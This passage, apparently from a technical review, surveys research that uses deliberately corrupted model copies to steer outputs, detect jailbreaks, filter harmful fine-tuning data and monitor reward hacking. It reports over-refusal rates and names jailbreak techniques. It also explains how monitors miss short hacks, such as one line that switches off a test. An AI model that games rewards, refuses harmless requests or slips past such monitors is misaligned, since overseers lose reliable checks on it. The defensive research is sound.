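with α at 0.5. Over seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless answers rose from 71% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92%. Weakly protected models gained most. An uncensored Llama-2 went from 50% to 92%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct only had room to go from 92% to 97%. On general instructions, three models' win rate against an older OpenAI model fell by 2 percentage points on average, although one of them lost 7, and the share of truthful answers on a separate test fell by 0.6 points. Tuning took less than three minutes per model, but generation requires two inputs at every step. Zhao and colleagues checked helpfulness on general instructions and factual questions, which are not designed to reveal over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests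 that merely sound dangerous.

With hand-written prompts, none of the gain came from making the subtracted copy harmful. Subtracting a copy that had been told to be harmful gave 84.4% harmless answers, and subtracting a copy with no instruction gave 85.4%. The tuned adversarial prompt did better. On the uncensored Llama-2, with the safeguarding prompt in place, the harmless share over three benchmarks averaged 79% with the unprompted copy subtracted and 95% with the adversarial one subtracted. On an uncensored Llama-3, the difference was only 97% against 99%.

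The adversarial prompt only helped when the other side of the pair had a safety prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same two models a hand-written safety prompt and subtracted the adversarial one, 87% of answers were harmless on average. When they subtracted it without a safety prompt on the other side, only 17% were. An uncensored model probably produces much the same logits with the adversarial prompt as without it, so subtracting half of one set from the other roughly halves every logit and leaves their order almost unchanged. For the contrast to produce refusals, one side of the pair has to favour refusing.

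### The sentinel and the intruder

*SafeAligner* returns to separately trained twins. The researchers collected 628 harmful requests and gave each a safe answer, written by GPT-4, and a harmful answer, written by a Llama-3 model with its safety training undone. They checked the answers by hand, then fine-tuned a "sentinel" on the safe ones and an "intruder" on the harmful ones. The rule for steering a third model subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

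new score = (1 − α) × model's probability + α × (sentinel's probability − intruder's probability)

This removes the "Zebra" problem in a different way. If the twins in the earlier example act as sentinel and intruder, subtracting the intruder's probabilities from the sentinel's gives "Sorry" a score of 0.71 and "Sure" a score of −0.71. "Zebra" scores only 0.0002, because the difference between two tiny probabilities is also tiny. A drawback arises when the method applies the softmax function to these scores. They all lie between −1 and 1, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a perfect score would give a token a probability of only about 0.003%. Always choosing the top token still works, but random sampling needs a further restriction, such as keeping only a few of the top candidates.

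The researchers tested the method against five kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4 rating safety and general quality from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores with and without steering.

| Model steered | Safety under jailbreaks | General quality (MT-Bench) | Time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.37 → 4.92 | 4.24 → 4.26 | 1.06 times |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1.83 → 4.24 | 3.79 → 3.76 | 1.18 times |
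| Phi-3-small | 3.15 → 4.82 | 4.21 → 4.02 | 1.07 times |

A written reminder to behave responsibly did even better on Llama-3, scoring a perfect 5.00, but scored only 2.14 on Qwen1.5. Small twins again helped, with a pair of half a billion parameters each raising the safety of Qwen1.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters by more than 25%. Raising α made every model safer and less capable, and the researchers recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6.

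The training data suggest that the twins differ in more than harmfulness. In the harm categories the paper lists, safe answers average about 15 to 21 tokens and harmful ones about 180 to 270. The sentinel learned to refuse briefly and the intruder learned to comply at length, and the fine-tuning data contained no harmless requests. The difference between the twins could therefore represent refusing just as well as avoiding harm. The quality scores suggest that the model still handles ordinary requests well, but none of the four benchmarks was made up of harmless requests that look harmful, which would distinguish refusing from avoiding harm.

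Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) switches off safety-related neurons during fine-tuning so that the model learns to refuse in other ways. Despite its title, it does not subtract a corrupted twin when the model generates text.

### When subtraction ruins the answer

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about quality in *CARE*. In a pilot study, they subtracted an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the original, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But on requests the model had answered safely without steering, its win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge, fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

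The formula explains much of the collapse. Like Zhao and colleagues, they computed the clean model's logits minus α times the corrupted model's, which is the same as

(1 − α) × clean logits + α × (clean logits − corrupted logits)

As α grows, the clean model's preferences fade, and at 1 only the difference between the two models is left. Everything they agree on, including grammar and relevance, has cancelled. This is useful for scoring a finished text, but a model can't write without what was cancelled. For the twins in the example, this formula gives "Sorry" a score of 3 and "Zebra" −0.5 when α is 0.5. When α is 1, "Sorry" still scores 3 but "Zebra" scores 4. The DExperts formula keeps the whole of the steered model at any α, so the same α has a quite different effect in the two methods.

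Hu and colleagues' formula also has no plausibility rule. Their sampler discards unlikely tokens only after the subtraction, when a nonsense token may already rank near the top. They also instructed the uncensored model to be "flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest", so the subtraction affected more than harmfulness. Garbled answers are less likely to be harmful, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from the garbling.

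They then applied the contrast only when a classifier, which checked the text every 20 tokens, raised an alarm. The program deleted the latest 40 tokens and rewrote them with the contrast, up to five times. With α at 1, this left 4.57% of answers harmful and a quality score of 49.63. Rewriting without the contrast left 10.06% harmful with a quality score of 58.34, so using the corrupted model did reduce harmful answers. But having the model criticise its own draft before continuing was about as safe and gave better quality without a corrupted model, with 4.53% of answers harmful and a quality score of 55.95. The safety figures for all three methods are probably too favourable, because the same classifier raised the alarms and counted the harmful answers at the end.

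### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on most safety tests, so Qi and colleagues included harmless requests, such as the video game question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" They isolated the tendency to refuse by running a model with and without the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" and taking the difference. Neither copy is harmful, so the difference reflects only refusal. The table averages their results for Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen3.

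| How the program uses the difference | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 29.52% | 99.48% |
| Always adds it | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| Always subtracts it | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Decides at each token | 19.16% | 99.55% |

Always adding the difference stopped very few additional malicious requests but blocked many more harmless ones. In the last row, the program adds the difference if the refusing copy's most likely token is also the model's own most likely token and the model is confident enough. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. The contrast therefore only amplifies the model's existing tendency to refuse or answer. Because the program intervenes only in the first few tokens, it added only 2 to 5% to the time per token. General quality rose slightly, from 4.43 to 4.49 out of 5. SelfCD, an earlier method that subtracts a similar difference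 on every request, took about twice as long per token as normal decoding and scored 3.88 for quality.

Subtracting a harmful twin may be less blunt than adding refusals. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) made a harmful copy of a model by fine-tuning it on about 100 harmful questions and answers. For each token, they took the higher of the model's probability and the harmful copy's, rescaled these values, and subtracted nearly all of the result from the model's distribution. On Llama-2, this step cut the share of harmful answers from 20% to 1.9% on one benchmark and from 49.1% to 5.5% on another.

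The full method also shifts the model's activations towards those produced by examples of safe answers. With both parts, Llama-2's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.9 to 46.5. SafeDecoding, a method that steers towards a copy with extra safety training, refused 80.3% of the same harmless requests. The two methods differ in more than the direction of steering, so the gap can't be attributed to the corrupted twin alone. Mistral also kept its low refusal rate of 5.2% under Banerjee and colleagues' method, but it still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the requests in the first benchmark, down from 65%.

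## Can the gap between twins flag harmful text?

Steering uses the gap between twins to choose a model's next words, but the same gap can also score existing text. An early example is *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), which adapted the DExperts rule to rewriting. The method masks words that may be toxic, and a base model fills them in with its predictions adjusted by a clean and a corrupted twin. If the twins' predictions differ enough to change the base model's choice, a milder word replaces the original; otherwise the original word returns. A detector has no base model, so the score alone has to separate harmful from harmless text.

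### Detecting jailbreaks

Li, Karan and Chen (2025) tried this on jailbreaks in *Blink of an eye*. Most of their paper is a theory of why a model's behaviour can change within a few tokens. They treat a model as a mixture of modes, here one that produces harmful answers and one that produces safe ones. The two modes may produce similar text up to some point and then diverge within a short "critical window", after which almost nothing produced by one mode could have come from the other. When a user makes a harmful request, the window comes at the very start of the answer, because the safe mode always opens with some form of refusal. In one experiment, starting Llama's answer with only the first few words of "Sure, here is how to" was enough to make harmful answers much more likely.

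By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text came from the harmful mode is

P(harmful mode | text) = w × p_harmful(text) / p(text)

where w is the harmful mode's share of the mixture and p is the probability under the model as a whole. The theory therefore predicts that the ratio p_harmful / p should be high for harmful text. Nobody can extract the harmful mode from a real model, so the researchers used a corrupted twin in its place, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA to stop refusing. The original Llama was the clean twin.

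The harmful test examples were successful jailbreaks, where a classifier had judged Llama's answer both harmful and helpful. The benign examples were ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake but Llama had answered. The table gives recall, the percentage of jailbreaks caught, when 1% of benign examples raise a false alarm. Flagging at random would catch 1% of jailbreaks.

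| Jailbreak | Ratio, prompt | Ratio, answer | Llama alone, prompt | Llama alone, answer | Activation detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN (automated search for a wording) | 0 | 8.2 | 0 | 20.5 | 100 |
| GCG (automated search, often gibberish) | 0 | 3.0 | 57.6 | 15.0 | 95.6 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 0 | 6.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 83.3 |
| Many-shot (many examples of compliance) | 6.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 100 |
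| Multi-turn (request spread over messages) | 2.8 | 0 | 5.6 | 57.0 | 87.3 |
| Prefill (answer already begun) | 7.7 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Miscellaneous | 0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 66.3 |

The ratio never caught more than a tenth of any category. It caught nothing in four categories when applied to prompts and nothing in two when applied to answers. The "Llama alone" columns are a perplexity baseline that uses only the clean twin's log-probability. On answers, this baseline beat the ratio in every category except PAIR, so adding the corrupted twin mostly made the detector worse. A small classifier from earlier work, trained on activations, did far better than either.

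Li and colleagues suggest that the non-refusing copy may be a poor substitute for the model's real harmful mode. The theory also implies a limit on the signal. Because p includes the harmful mode with share w, p(text) is at least w × p_harmful(text), so the ratio p_harmful(text)/p(text) can't exceed 1/w. The ratio can reach 100 if a prompt leads to a harmful answer one time in a hundred, but only 1.11, a log ratio of about 0.1, if a jailbreak works nine times in ten. A good jailbreak makes the clean twin behave like the corrupted one, so the gap closes when a warning is needed. All the harmful answers in this test also came from the clean twin, whose own text scores below zero on average.

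Scoring the prompt avoids that problem, but learning to stop refusing changes how a copy answers, and there is little reason to expect it to predict users' requests differently from the original.

### Scoring training data token by token

The corrupted twin has been more useful for cleaning training data. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and harmful ones can undo the model's safety training. Earlier filters such as SEAL, which learns to rank examples using a separate safe dataset, drop whole examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, drop individual tokens instead. They had found that fine-tuning shifted a model towards harmful behaviour most strongly in the first few tokens of an answer, but also at scattered later positions. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer during training made the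 model safer but less useful.

Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes two copies of the base model, a "safety-degraded" one on harmful conversations and a "utility-oriented" one on useful examples. Each token in the customer's data then gets the score

score = loss under the utility model − loss under the degraded model

A token's loss is its negative log-probability, so the difference between the two models' losses is the log-likelihood ratio, with the degraded model as the corrupted twin and the utility model as the clean one. TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset together and removes the top 10% from the training objective. These tokens stay in the text as context, but the model is no longer trained to produce them.

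The researchers split the score into two parts by adding and subtracting the base model's log-probability:

score = [log p_base − log p_utility] + [log p_degraded − log p_base]

They call the first bracket the utility-related score and the second the safety-related score. A token gets a high total if training on useful data made it less likely, if training on harmful data made it more likely, or both. With invented probabilities, two tokens can get the same score for quite different reasons:

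| Token | Base | Utility model | Degraded model | Utility part | Safety part | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Harmful training made token A four times as likely. It did not change the probability of token B, which scores just as high only because the useful examples rarely contained it.

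For the main test, the customer's dataset was a mixture of 90,000 useful examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole mixture, so 50 means no improvement. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Safety (Anthropic HH) | Safety (HEx-PHI) | Utility (SlimOrca) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens dropped | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 |
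| DSIR | 67.4 | 60.8 | 53.8 |
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 |

The gains are large, but they are measured against a badly damaged model and don't show that the TOSS model is safe. By a count based on refusal phrases, the model trained on everything failed to refuse 87.0% of the HEx-PHI requests, and the TOSS model failed to refuse 54.5%. That count probably overstates the danger, since some TOSS answers turned the user down without a standard phrase (one begins "Oh no, little one!"). A judge that rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 gave the two models average scores of 4.18 and 2.72, respectively.

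Improving both safety and utility required both reference models. Using only the degraded model improved safety but sharply reduced utility, because the filter also removed tokens that the task needed. Using only the utility model improved utility but not safety. Averaging the scores over each example and dropping whole examples did much worse than dropping individual tokens. Dropping the same share of tokens from every example also did much worse, because harmful examples contain far more high-scoring tokens than harmless ones.

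TOSS-Pro improves the degraded model in a loop:

1. Score every token in the customer's data with the current pair of models.
2. Go down the ranking from the highest score, collecting the example each token belongs to, until there are enough different examples.
3. Add these examples to the harmful training set and fine-tune the degraded model on it again.
4. Repeat, then use the final degraded model to choose which tokens to drop.

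One round raised the HEx-PHI win rate from 87.5 to 91.1, and a second raised it to 93.8. Adding randomly chosen examples instead gave a win rate of 87.4.

### Harm or source?

The two reference models differ in more than how harmful they are. The degraded model learned from a sample of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour. The utility model learned from a sample of OpenOrca, a large collection of questions with answers written by other language models. The utility model's learning rate was a tenth of the degraded model's, so training probably changed the two copies of the base model by different amounts.

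The customer's mixture has the same two origins. Its harmful part comes from Anthropic's red-teaming data and its useful part from SlimOrca, a selection from OpenOrca. Filtering by a score that reflected only a text's source would therefore remove mostly harmful tokens. Harmful examples lost many tokens while many harmless ones lost almost none, which is consistent with the score detecting either harmful content or the text's source.

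Some of the results suggest that the method works partly by recognising which dataset a text came from. DSIR, which scores examples by comparing their short word sequences with those of a safe dataset, beat SEAL on one of the two safety tests without using a harmful model. The refinement loop also recovers surprisingly well from a poor start. On Llama-2-7B, a degraded model trained on only 500 harmful examples gave a HEx-PHI win rate of 43.8, worse than no filtering. Two rounds of refinement raised the rate to 73.9, almost the same as the 74.4 reached from 1,300 examples. The final model must have learned mostly from the customer's data, and a loop of this kind will sharpen whatever distinction it starts with, whether that is between harmful and safe text or between sources.

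TOSS also gained much less when the researchers replaced the red-teaming conversations with seemingly harmless examples known to weaken safety. Its win rates on the two safety tests were 57.6 and 55.8, compared with 51.8 and 55.6 for SEAL. The gain was presumably smaller partly because the unfiltered data did less damage, which left less room for improvement.

There is also contrary evidence. In one test, the degraded model was trained on no harmful examples about privacy, and the researchers then added such examples to the customer's data from a different source, an Nvidia safety dataset. The share of HEx-PHI requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 87.6% to 53.0%, about as much as before. But that share is an average over many kinds of harm, so the drop doesn't establish that the filter caught the privacy examples.

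The better evidence comes from *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method and tests TOSS on Alpaca and Dolly. These are general instruction datasets from which anything related to safety had been removed, so there was no harmful source to detect. The table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on Dolly, with each filter masking 20% of the data.

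| Model fine-tuned | No filter | TOSS scores from another model | TOSS scores from the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.5 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.2 | 53.7 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.4 | 43.3 | 32.5 |

When the twins were copies of the model being fine-tuned, TOSS helped every time, which source recognition can't easily explain. Scores from another model's twins helped much less, and on two of the four models they did harm. On every model but Phi-3, masking tokens at random worked about as well or better. Wu and colleagues blame tokenisation, since one model may treat "malware" as a single token and another may split it into "mal" and "ware". The score may also depend on the model because what weakens one model's safety may not weaken another's. Either way, the score depends on more than the text. Scoring is also slow.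 It took 675 minutes for about 14,000 Dolly examples with Gemma-2-27B, compared with 118 minutes for Wu and colleagues' own method of masking parts of answers.

For this purpose, it may even be useful for a filter to react to format. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 chosen examples with no harmful content raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Removing such text could protect a model, so TOSS can work as a filter even if its score doesn't measure harmful content.

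Harmful and harmless examples that are otherwise alike can show whether a score detects the harmful part of an example. Reddy and colleagues tested a different score this way, using the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples from the emergent misalignment experiments. They computed each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients of the misaligned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The gradients of insecure examples were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Applying the TOSS score to the same pairs would be a useful check.

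### The words that separate an aligned model from its base

Another way to find out what a gap measures is to look at which words produce it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had safety training, with the base model it was made from. Neither is a deliberately corrupted copy. They had the aligned model answer harmful questions safely, ran both models over its answers, and recorded the probability each gave to every possible next token. A token's score is

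d(token) = average of (aligned model's probability − base model's probability)

taken over all positions in all answers. As in SafeAligner, subtracting probabilities keeps very rare tokens from dominating. The researchers called the 50 highest-scoring tokens "safety tokens". The top ten were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

These words are pieces of sentences like "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide", so the gap here reflects the wording of refusals. None of them relates to crime or weapons. Some may come from the way an assistant talks in general, because the aligned model differs from its base by all of its instruction training, not only the safety part. Running the same comparison on harmless questions would help separate the two. The list can't be used to flag harmful text, because it includes commas, which are also common in harmful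 answers.

The safety tokens do affect what a model does. The base model gave unsafe answers to 33.5% of harmful prompts. The researchers added 5 to the logits of the 50 safety tokens at every step, which makes each about 148 times as likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and the rate fell to 0.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Forbidding the safety tokens raised the rate to 41.5%, a much smaller change than boosting them produced. The random tokens are a weak control, though. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so boosting random ones may hardly alter the output, whereas boosting commas and "or" at every step could lower the rate by garbling the answers, since garbled answers are usually safe.

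*GradShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a single model during fine-tuning, using only the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". This difference began to fall as attacks began to succeed more often. It dropped sharply after training on one harmful example but stayed fairly stable after training on one benign example.

Wang and colleagues use their list of safety tokens to protect models during fine-tuning. Their method, PACT, penalises a model if its probabilities for these tokens drift from those of the original aligned model, and barely constrains other tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, with 10% harmful data mixed in. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PACT reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 95.0% to 13.5% and accuracy on the news task from 89.9% to 89.1%.

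The list accounts for only part of this. Penalising drift over the whole vocabulary already brought the attack rate down to 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting them by their scores gave 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the aligned model's input. When that input is a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer, the model's tendency to refuse weakens and it becomes a poor reference. The researchers therefore blended in the predictions it makes when given only the answer so far. A final adjustment, which relaxes this blending later in the answer, gave the 13.5%. The jailbreak detector may have the same weakness, since its clean twin also processes the text that misled it.

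## Can a reward-hacking twin help to catch reward hacking?

Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, can be hard to spot from the answer alone, because text written to satisfy a grader often looks like good work. Several groups have therefore looked for hacking in a model's activations. A detector needs examples of hacking, and a twin deliberately corrupted to hack can supply as many as researchers want.

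One way to make such a twin is to fine-tune a model on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short writing and coding tasks that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025. Each prompt describes a scoring rule that a model can exploit. In a typical task, a letter of recommendation earns points for positive words, and the hacked letter piles on superlatives without evidence. Taylor and colleagues found that training on such harmless-looking hacks can make a model misaligned more broadly. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 973 of the dataset's 1,073 tasks come with both a hacked and an honest answer to the same prompt, which makes it easy to build a matched clean twin.

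### A monitor built from two adapters

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained two LoRA adapters for the same model. The hack adapter learned from School of Reward Hacks, while the control adapter learned from the general instructions in Alpaca. They then built a monitor as follows:

1. Run both adapters and record the activations for every token in the model's last four layers.
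2. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder on the activations from both adapters.
3. On separate data, compress the autoencoder's output to its main directions of variation, and fit a linear classifier (logistic regression) that tells the hack adapter's activations from the control's.
4. For a new answer, let each layer's classifier give every token a probability of hacking, and average these over the tokens and then over the layers.
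5. Flag the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In one common version, it turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, and training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring ĥ close to h. Because only a few features can be active at once, many correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Wilhelm and colleagues used 8,000 features per layer. The autoencoder receives no labels, and information about hacking enters only in the third step, through the identity of the adapter.

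They tested the monitor on three model families. They also trained adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data and the rest from Alpaca, none of which the monitor had seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gamed the scoring rule in its prompt. The table compares the monitor's flags with those judgements using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks the monitor flags).

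| Hacking data in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| All (hack adapter) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor's average score also rose with the share of hacking data, almost steadily for Falcon and Llama but less clearly for Qwen.

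### Hacking, or the hacking dataset?

These F1 scores are less informative than they look. If GPT-4o found no hacks by the control adapters and the monitor raised no alarms, F1 is strictly zero divided by zero, so the perfect scores presumably just record that agreement. For the hack adapters, a monitor could get the reported scores without being able to tell a hacked answer from an honest one by the same adapter. If it flagged every answer, its recall would be 1, its precision would be the share q of answers that GPT-4o considered hacks, and its F1 would be 2q / (1 + q). That gives 0.961, the Llama score, if q is 92.5%, and 0.784, the Qwen score, if q is 64.5%.

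The labels make this a real possibility. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the labels identify the model variant that produced an answer. An honest answer from the hack adapter therefore counts as hacking during training. This might explain why the Qwen monitor did worst on the pure hack adapter, one of the two it was trained on. If the classifier learned to flag everything from that adapter, it would disagree with GPT-4o whenever the adapter answered honestly.

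The two adapters also differ in much more than hacking. One was trained on tasks that come with a scoring rule and the other on general instructions, so they probably picked up different styles and habits. Wilhelm and colleagues gave both adapters identical prompts at test time, so the monitor can't rely on differences between prompts, but it can still rely on any other differences that the training sets produced.

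The mixtures rule out the possibility that the monitor simply memorised accidental features of the two adapters it was trained on, because each mixed adapter came from its own training run. But the share of hacking examples and the share of text from School of Reward Hacks rise together in these mixtures, so a detector of that dataset's style would produce the same rising curve. Wilhelm and colleagues cautiously describe the monitor's output as a signal of "reward-hacking exposure" rather than of hacking.

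Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. Suppose a 600-token answer contains one 10-token line that switches off a test. If those tokens score 1 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.115 and the monitor misses the hack. Averaging hides a trait much less when it runs through the whole answer, as style does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a classifier that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, so it stays sensitive to a short hack in a long response.

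Researchers could largely settle whether the monitor responds to hacking or to the dataset by training a matched clean twin. This third adapter would be trained on the 973 honest answers from School of Reward Hacks and scored with the existing monitor. A high score would mean that the monitor responds to the dataset rather than to hacking. Researchers could also build the mixtures from hacked and honest answers to the same tasks, so that only the amount of hacking varied. An even easier check needs no new training. GPT-4o has already judged which answers are hacks, so researchers could take a single mixed adapter and see whether those answers score higher than the others.

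### Recovering a reward and splitting it

Some reward hacking arises without anyone planting it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, which imitates human preferences imperfectly. The trained model may learn to give long answers, which can score well even when they are worse. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after this training to try to work out what the training rewarded.

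They start from the relation that Rafailov and colleagues used: the reward equals the log-likelihood ratio of the trained model to its baseline, up to a scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. IR³ estimates this reward from samples, so it does not need either model's probabilities. For each prompt, the researchers take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. A separate network gives each answer a score R, and training raises

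exp(R of the trained model's answer) / sum of exp(R) over all five answers

This is the probability that the network picks out the trained model's answer. If that answer scores 3 and the other four score 1, 0, 0 and −1, the probability is 0.80, compared with 0.20 for a random guess. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels because all five answers share it.

So far, the only label is again which model wrote the answer, so the recovered reward includes everything that RLHF taught, good and bad. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward ranked answers much like the true reward, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

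The next step separates the hacking from the rest. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's final activations into features, and because the last layer is linear, the reward becomes a sum of one contribution per feature. The researchers then need about 100 to 500 answers that they already know to be hacks. For each feature they compute

(average contribution on the hacks − average contribution overall) / standard deviation overall

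and count the feature as hacking if this exceeds 2 and the feature raises the reward on the hacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for restating the question contributes 0.6 on the hacks and 0.1 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its value is 2.5, so it goes into the hacking part. A feature for giving relevant facts might contribute 0.9 on the hacks, but if it contributes 0.8 overall with a standard deviation of 0.3, its value is only 0.33 and it stays in the clean part.

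In models that had learned to write overlong answers, this procedure found 22 hacking features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for needless caveats and three for padding with lists. The size of the hacking part identified hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length and 0.68 for the original reward. The AUROC was 0.91 in a synthetic test of over-optimisation and 0.86 for models that had become too cautious.

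Further training that rewarded the clean part and penalised the hacking part cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the split captures something about caution beyond the identity of the model, because penalising everything RLHF had taught would probably have weakened the useful refusals too.

However, the method depends heavily on the known hacks. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like in a given field, which limits the method's use against unexpected hacks. The examples also need to resemble ordinary answers in topic and style, or features for topic and style could end up in the hacking part.

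### Training a model to find new hacks

A fixed set of examples goes out of date when a model finds a new exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, addresses this by training two models against each other. The "Hacker", a language model, learns to exploit a fixed reward model, and the "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits. The Hacker is a corrupted twin that keeps changing during training.

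The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's activations and outputs A, the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker learns to maximise

reward + λ × log A − β × (its divergence from the starting model)

The middle term penalises answers that the Auditor flags as exploits, and the last term keeps the Hacker from producing gibberish. The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred in an existing dataset, and its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Prompts for both groups come from the same distribution. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker's exploits are getting past it, and its training continues to include old exploits so that it can still detect them.

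Not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit, so the researchers filter its answers. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer from the dataset, and a Hacker answer gets the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's reward minus the preferred answer's, divided by the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer match in the direction they differ from the rejected one in the reward model's activations. Suppose the rewards are 1 for the rejected answer, 2 for the preferred one and 4 for the Hacker's, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer seems to improve on the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.1, the Hacker's answer earns its reward in some other way, S is 1.8, and the answer is a good candidate for an exploit.

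The researchers compared several ways to choose the exploit examples, and the comparison shows how much labelling by source worsens the results. The table gives the Auditor's average AUROC and the hacking that remained after they used the Auditor to train Llama-3.1-8B.

| Hacker answers used as exploits | AUROC | Sycophantic answers | Hacked code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
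| Those with a high G | 0.78 | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| Those that task-specific checks confirmed | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| Those with a high S | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |

In the first row, the Auditor learns to identify which source an answer came from, much like the classifier of Wilhelm and colleagues. This works fairly well, but choosing the examples by what the answer does works better.

Because of the filter, the Auditor might have learned the shortcut of measuring only C, the agreement with the preferred direction. To check, the researchers built a test set in which the genuine answers had a low C and the exploits a high one. On this set, the AUROC of an Auditor trained with C alone fell from 0.70 to 0.57, while that of the full version fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

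On 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's average score was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. This result is harder to interpret because the genuine answers came from the human preference data, the same source as the Auditor's genuine training examples, and some of the separation could come from recognising that source.

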